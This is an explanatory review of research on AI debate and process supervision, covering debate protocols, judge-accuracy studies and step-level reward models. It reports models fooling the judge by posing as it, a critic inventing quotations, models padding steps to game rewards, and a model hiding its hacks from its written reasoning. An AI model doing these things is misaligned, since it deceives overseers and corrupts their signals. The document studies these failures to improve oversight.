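In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found several ways a dishonest debater could cheat, such as making an ambiguous statement and settling on a convenient meaning later, and changed the rules to prevent this. For AI debaters, they proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of what was said afterward.

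They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, which is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number.

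Splitting the argument further doesn't help. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A dishonest debater can also claim that a long, correct argument contains an error, and the judge can barely tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject the RSA argument itself, because factoring is known to be hard. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a convincing equivalent for every physics question they studied.

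They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or still holds despite a few errors. They thought many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be right from experience and intuition that they cannot break down into steps a layperson could verify.

### Two replies from theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. One model writes out its whole argument, and the other points to a faulty step. Under the paper's assumptions, the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. If an AI drafts a contract, a person might check a few sentences, whether the contract has ten pages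 or a thousand.

Debate works because the opponent can inspect every step. Its main drawback is that the model therefore has to write out reasoning that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. For a large software change, that would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the older approach of examining only one branch of an argument but changed the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then says whether one of his estimates is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further, until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gains reward if Bob's estimate was off in the direction she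 named and loses reward if it was off in the other. The protocol measures his error against his own later estimates in the middle rounds, and against the human's judgement in the last round.

Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick on that subclaim, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore can't benefit from a flaw she hides from Bob.

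Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward without needing much more computing power than she does. However, the bound on his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims she makes at once, including a factor of 2 to the power 3*q* for *q* subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is only practical when each split is small.

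An honest Alice also faces a new difficulty, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. Her guarantee of winning requires her argument to be stable. For a stability of ρ, the condition is

$$\Pr(\text{subclaim } i \text{ is wrong}) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low ρ means a robust argument. If two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to undermine it. The guaranteed reward for honesty is (1/ρ)^(*d* + 1) for an argument with *d* levels of splitting, so it falls quickly as ρ or *d* grows. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the reward is 1/4,096 of a point.

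The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Barnes and Christiano's problem therefore limits which true claims a model can defend, instead of letting it defend false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### Tests on people and language models, 2022 to 2024

The first tests with written arguments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Freelance writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three supporting quotations. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the passage. They did best when they saw the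 quotations without the arguments.

The two writers had not answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also selected 16 strong judges and gave them up to five minutes per decision. After reading both rounds, the judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Without the arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

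In both studies, the judges could look at the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld it from them. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, as debaters and judges. A debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, losing a few points for each extra round.

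"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while in 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence. With more skilled experts, the first problem should become less common and the second more common. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

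Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a benefit with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo and hid the QuALITY stories from the judges. To make the debaters more persuasive, they sampled 16 versions of each argument and kept the one another model rated most convincing.

| Judge accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
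| Michael and colleagues, human experts and judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters, debaters had an advantage when arguing for the correct answer, and the advantage grew with their skill. More persuasive debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is good evidence for Irving and colleagues' bet, at least when debaters can quote from a source. As with pixels in the MNIST game, a liar can choose a misleading verified quotation but cannot fake one.

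Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, which ordinary assistants are not told to do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added a second baseline, in which the judge answered the question directly, and new tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But debate did not consistently beat direct answering when the judge could see everything the debaters could, according to a later summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Much of the gain on QuALITY may therefore have come from passing hidden information to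 the judge.

None of these studies trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which is the core of the original proposal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did, using DPO on debates in which a model argued with itself about QuALITY stories. AI judges answered more accurately after debates between models trained to win, but training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

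### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent could keep a model from reward hacking during reinforcement learning (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

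They used mathematics because they could measure the true accuracy, but the training never used the correct answers. In the debate version, the model first played Alice and wrote a solution. The same model, with a different prompt, then played Bob and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

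The team compared this with ordinary RLAIF, where Alice faced the same judge without Bob. To estimate an upper limit, they also trained a model with RLVR, where a program checked Alice's answer. On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR.

The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Under RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.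 Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it near the peak is more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

That gain is also less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three RLAIF runs and four debate runs with different settings, and there was only one RLVR run.

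The team also tested how much the judge mattered by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, RLAIF went wrong sooner and the single critique gave less protection. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. In another experiment, the team told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to a similar peak with or without Bob.

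Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, as raters do in RLHF. Alice learned to exploit these comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, but her accuracy peaked lower and later declined faster. Keeping the critic fixed while Alice trained was no better than RLAIF.

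Kenton and colleagues describe the results as an encouraging early step. Their paper reports a research experiment, not the training of a product.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate made training slower and harder to keep stable. The team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its RLAIF value to stabilize the two-player game. About half of each batch went to training Bob, which left less for improving Alice's solutions. The two roles also shared one set of weights, so learning one could interfere with the other. Separate models would have avoided this but needed twice the memory.

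Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The team limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised him for going over. This stopped him from dominating the game but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

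Bob did not become an honest critic even with the limits. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward rose only when the judge turned against Alice. He often pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question.

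In a separate experiment, the team tested whether Bob would do better with a different incentive. He learned to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. This is a problem for the original bet, because a model that knows a solution is wrong must also be able to persuade the judge.

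Other work in 2026 found less benefit from optimising the critic. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe their results, the solver became more accurate, but the critic won by making spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. They started from a Qwen3 model that could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this helps explain the different result. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their models, judges and training methods.

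Gould and colleagues imitated debate training by sampling many responses and keeping the best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic through self-play added little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition may also have mattered at DeepMind, where the model overtook the judge early in training.

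### Human judges and AI judges

Mathematics is also a domain where developers have little need for debate, since a program can check the answers and RLVR did better. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be most useful for tasks with no such check, such as open-ended research or value judgements, but warn that AI judges may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from flattery or persuasion on those tasks.

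In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual disputes that most people know little about. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

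The five human experiments produced 507 decisions. After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate led some people to correct their mistakes, but with two options to choose from, 57.6% is still closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to reliable supervision.

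The benefit was also less clear on related questions. When Carro and colleagues asked about a different aspect of the same topic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say the benefit carried over, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the judges no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Groups of AI judges did not do significantly better after debate. When similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the pattern reversed in more varied groups.

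Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often after its drop than people were after their improvement, so these results do not mean that people were better judges than the AI models. Both of those models also began with much less room to improve, and many of the people began with a false belief. The results do not contradict DeepMind's either, because Carro and colleagues did not train anything. They measured whether a debate improved a judge's immediate decision, whereas DeepMind measured whether the judge stayed reliable while a model was learning to exploit it.

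In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, where lying can only mean arguing against what one believes. They first recorded which side each model consistently took. The models were more persuasive when defending their own side, which fits the original bet that truth is easier to defend. Yet when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those for the side the debaters didn't hold as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Speaking second was also a significant advantage when debaters took turns. DeepMind's basic set-up gave Bob the last word, which may have helped him dominate.

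*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion without an opposing debater. Arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. When listeners started out unsure, the AI models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. The study suggests that truth's advantage might shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. In debates, however, Khan and colleagues found that truth's advantage grew with the debaters' skill. One likely reason is that an opponent could answer back, but their debaters could also support true answers with verified quotations.

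## Process supervision, from 2022

In process supervision, people mark every step of the model's working. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, is based only on the final answer. Most of the research has been on mathematics, where solutions divide easily into steps and a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Outcome and process reward models

With either kind of supervision, developers usually train a reward model on the marks. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a question *q* and a finished solution *x*, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024),

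$$p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{PRM}\big([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t\big)$$

where *x_t* is step *t*.

ORM labels cost almost nothing when an answer key exists, because a program can compare each sampled solution's final answer with the key. A PRM needs a label *y_t* for every step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training then typically minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

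A step that the PRM scores at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known study of the method. Its annotators stopped at the first mistake in each solution. Step labels therefore carry the same information as a single mark of "correct" when the solution is correct, and add only the location of the first error when it is wrong. Stopping there also means that, without an answer key, marking steps takes about as much effort as marking whole solutions, since anyone judging a whole solution must look for its first mistake anyway.

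To compare whole solutions, the developer has to turn the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.13. Other researchers use the lowest step score instead.

### Choosing, searching and training

Developers can use a PRM in three ways, and good results in one do not guarantee good results in another.

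The simplest way to use a process reward model (PRM) is best-of-N selection. A language model writes many solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

A PRM can also guide a search by scoring unfinished solutions. A program then extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This can save computing time, but one low score early on may eliminate a solution that would have worked.

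In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores become the reward, which requires a much more reliable PRM. When a PRM only selects or guides, its errors matter only if the model happens to write something the PRM overrates, but reinforcement learning trains the model to write more of whatever the PRM overrates.

### The argument for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) set out the safety case for process supervision. They worked at Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, and credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly. At the other, developers optimise the whole system for its final results.

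Their short-term argument concerns tasks with no outcome to train on, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. Waiting thirty years to reward a thirty-year forecast is impractical, but an expert can judge its reasoning now. Their long-term worry is that powerful systems will learn to game whatever outcome measure developers choose, with catastrophic results. A system supervised on its process has less to gain from gaming that measure.

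One unconvinced reader of the post thought limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome well than to specify and improve a complicated process. Experiments on mathematics cannot settle that disagreement, because outcomes in mathematics are easy to specify.

### Grade-school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human annotators found at least one bad step. The second measure matters most in settings like teaching, because a program can catch a wrong answer but not a bad explanation of a right one.

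In this study, "process-based" training included imitating human-written solutions as well as using a PRM. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels.

| Training | How the final answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Bad reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
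| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but far more of them rested on bad reasoning, which supports the safety case for process supervision. The evidence for PRMs is weaker, because the ORM did about as well once the model had imitated human solutions. The remaining differences are well within the noise. For the last two rows, the share of solutions with bad reasoning could be from about 0% to 7%, depending on whether one annotator or both had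 to object.

Uesato and colleagues explain this with a result that surprised them. Their ORM was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels. It had apparently learned to predict correct answers by recognising correct steps. They caution that this may be specific to the dataset.

Reinforcement learning with a PRM worked in this experiment, unlike in several later ones, and the procedure probably helps explain why. At each step, the model proposed 96 candidates and the program kept the one the PRM scored highest, with a limit of 15 steps per solution. The model then trained on the results by ordinary imitation. Each step counted as a separate episode, so a solution gained no advantage from having more steps. Using a reward model to choose each step at test time, instead of to rank finished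 solutions, raised the rate of wrong answers by one or two percentage points.

### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any RLHF), harder problems from the MATH competition dataset and about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

At first, labellers saw several possible next steps at a time, and the solution continued from one they approved. Many solutions went on and on with steps that were reasonable but made, in the team's words, "frustratingly slow progress". The team switched to showing complete solutions and ending the task at the first bad step. It also stopped choosing solutions at random and mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM had scored highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.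 In a smaller experiment, the team estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

Lightman and colleagues then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each method to choose one. They report that the PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. It could find rare correct solutions, including one to a trigonometry problem that the generator solved only 0.1% of the time.

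Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the ORM had about ten times as many. The team therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, which the large PRM labelled in place of humans. The small PRMs beat the small ORMs at every amount of data. The PRM also did better on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams released after GPT-4's pretraining data was compiled, scoring 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

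The PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counted five ways for Bob to return the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him. The PRM accepted this step and the wrong answer of 1/6.

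OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), claimed a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, meaning that the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. The company hoped that competitive pressure would therefore favour process supervision. OpenAI argued that it is safer because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process that happens to work.

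But Lightman and colleagues never trained the generator by reinforcement learning, though they called that a natural next step. They kept it fixed and tested only how well each reward model chose among finished answers. The experiment therefore shows that step labels make a better selector, but not that a model trained on step rewards would reason better or more safely. Step labels also took more human labour, since people had to read hundreds of thousands of steps for the PRM, while the ORM's labels came from an answer key.

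### Step labels without people

Labelling was expensive, so researchers soon began to automate it. In Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced in late 2023, a model completes the solution several times from the step being judged. If many of the attempts reach the right answer, the step is probably sound. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls this family of methods Monte Carlo estimation and describes the versions that use tree search as the most effective.

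Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of the method in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A model wrote eight completions from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. People don't have to label the steps, but a ten-step solution needs 80 completions.

The rule is also lenient. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but a completion recovers from it or guesses the answer 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds, so that the step counts as correct, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. An empty step such as "Let us think about the pattern" usually counts as correct too, because later attempts can still succeed.

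Automatic labelling also changes what the PRM learns, because the labels record whether the right answer could still be reached from a step, rather than whether a person thought the step was valid. Since these step labels are derived from final answers, the method needs an answer key. It therefore can't be used for a thirty-year forecast, and it loses much of the benefit that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind.

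### Why step rewards backfired

Gao and colleagues then tested whether PRMs that were good at choosing answers would also be good at training models. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The baseline, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding an ORM's score made no difference, probably because the answer key already provided the same information more reliably. Adding the PRM's step scores cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and it fell further after that.

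The model had learned to write many steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with lines such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but it never did the calculation. Its later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, which scored lower but still above zero. Since the reward was the sum of the step scores, every extra line increased it.

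Suppose, for example, that one response takes twelve trivial steps and never answers the question, and the PRM scores each step at 0.90. Another response is a sound five-step proof, with each step scored at 0.95.

| How the step scores combine | Twelve trivial steps | Five-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.8 | 4.75 |
| Sum, plus 5 points for a correct answer | 10.8 | 9.75 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.77 |
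| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The PRM scores each step of the proof higher, and both the product and the minimum rank it higher, but the sum reverses the order. The second row uses the weights from Gao and colleagues' experiment, where a correct answer was worth five times the maximum score for one step. Even that bonus doesn't put the proof first, because six trivial steps at 0.90 are worth more than a correct answer.

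Best-of-N selection avoids this because developers normally combine the scores by product or minimum. Lightman and colleagues also had a "neutral" label for steps that were correct but made no progress, which they could count as good or bad when scoring a solution. The PRM chose the right answer 78.2% of the time with one choice and 77.4% with the other. They counted neutral steps as good, which is harmless when selecting among solutions, but a model trained on the sum of such scores would get full credit for steps that make no progress.

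Reward models had not always failed in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek's own DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, both strong mathematical models, had used them as part of their training. DeepSeek nevertheless dropped PRMs for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and listed them in its report among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
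- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling is difficult to scale up.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Its report gives no measurements from the attempt, so outsiders can't tell how hard the team tried or which problem was decisive. The reward hacking, at least, is consistent with what Gao and colleagues found.

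The first objection became more serious as models began to reason at length. Lightman and colleagues had trained their generator to put each step on its own line, in solutions that mostly moved forward. A reasoning model tries an idea and backtracks when it fails. It is unclear whether the failed idea was a mistake or a useful part of the search, and a rule that stops at the first error would treat everything after it as lost. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason mainly through RLVR and did not grade the individual steps.

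### Clip, Delta, PURE and PRIME

The hack comes largely from adding up the scores, so the simplest repairs change how they add up. Gao and colleagues propose two. Their "Clip" method subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_t = \min(r_t - \eta,\; 0)$$

Good steps then get a reward of zero and bad steps get a negative reward. With the threshold η at 0.95, the twelve trivial steps total −0.6 and the proof totals 0. Their "Delta" method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are summed, every score except the first step's cancels, so the total cannot grow with length.

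With both methods, accuracy on MATH reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the final-answer reward alone. The methods stopped the PRM from doing damage, but it added less than one percentage point. They also helped the other 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models in the study, except for one model on one measure. The strongest of these models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, went from 83.30% to 83.38% when it gave its single most likely answer.

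Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built their method, PURE, around the minimum. They point out that developers who use PRMs to choose answers often judge a solution by its worst step, while standard reinforcement learning adds up all future rewards. PURE brings training into line with selection by reweighting the step scores:

$$r_t^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_t/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_t$$

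The weights favour low scores. As *T* approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the other steps' scores drop to zero. Standard software can then add up the new scores, and the solution's total equals the lowest original step score.

The PURE paper illustrates the difference with a wrong nine-step solution from a real training run, in which the first three steps only discuss what to do. The process reward model used here can give negative scores. Ordinary summation gives the opening step 2.54 points, so training makes the discussion more likely and the attempted solution less likely. If this happens often enough, the model learns to plan without solving anything. With PURE's weights (and *T* at 1), every step gets a negative value, from −0.14 for the opening step to −0.32 for the first incorrect step, which should get the largest penalty.

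Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models this way, using a PRM fitted to OpenAI's human labels. Summing the rewards made training collapse almost at once, so automatic labelling cannot fully explain the hack. When they took the minimum instead, the models matched the performance of training on verifiable rewards in about 30% as many steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when it also received verifiable rewards on a tenth of the data, averaging 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

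PURE did not end reward hacking. It scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a step can never raise the score and may lower it, which encourages models to write less. Cheng and colleagues saw models put everything into a single step, or write no real steps at all, and had to adjust other parts of the algorithm to prevent this. Training could also collapse within five updates when the program that checked final answers accepted long, repetitive responses, which is a failure of the verifiable reward rather than the PRM.

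PRIME, which Cui and colleagues published in 2025, deals with the cost of labels and retraining. It trains a second language model, π_φ, only on whether complete answers were right. The reward for each token is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the ratio that DPO uses, applied one token at a time. The rewards add up to a single score for the whole answer, and training fits that score to the correct-or-incorrect label. Filler can lower the score, so an answer doesn't score higher just for being longer. Developers don't have to define or label steps, and they can keep updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers. PRIME thus partly answers all three of DeepSeek's objections by giving up human judgement of the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues note that such methods still depend heavily on an answer key.

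PURE's human-trained PRM stays closer to the original idea. Yet its tests were also on mathematics, where a developer can simply check the answer.

### Written critiques, formal checks and agents

An ordinary PRM gives each step a score without explanation, while a generative PRM writes out a check of the step before giving its verdict. A generative PRM is close to a critic model, which, unlike the critics in debate, isn't rewarded for winning an argument. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing PRMs usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to critique each step. A written check takes longer to produce, but it can redo a calculation and a person can read it. It is still a model's judgment and can be wrong, so reinforcement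 learning could exploit its mistakes.

Formal methods avoid that problem for some steps. In a formal proof, every line names the rule that justifies it, and a program can check whether the rule applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work by Kamoi and colleagues that trains step-level verifiers on labels from proof checking instead of from human annotators. The verifiers themselves are still learned models.

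*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* goes further by doing without the learned model. Language models solve tasks by combining operations with declared inputs and outputs, and a program checks each operation against its declaration. The paper argues that a PRM brings back, at the step level, the opacity and scope for gaming that RLVR had removed at the level of final answers. A direct check avoids this weakness but covers less. If an operation is supposed to return a list of dates, a program can confirm that it did, but not that the task needed a list of dates.

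Agent tasks, in which a model browses websites or edits software over many actions, seem like a natural use for PRMs, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which actions helped. But an action is harder to judge than a line of algebra. An agent that opens the wrong file may have wasted a moment or ruled out a possibility. Researchers therefore estimate an action's value from how the task turns out, as Math-Shepherd did earlier and Xi and colleagues did in 2025. A PRM trained on these estimates predicts success more than it judges reasoning.

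### When training reaches the reasoning

The safety case for process supervision rested on the assumption that rewarding good reasoning would produce good reasoning, but training might change only what the model writes down. This concern has become pressing because developers now read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour and need it to stay informative.

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gave an example from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but the features of solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the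 model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone searching the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Cheng says that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

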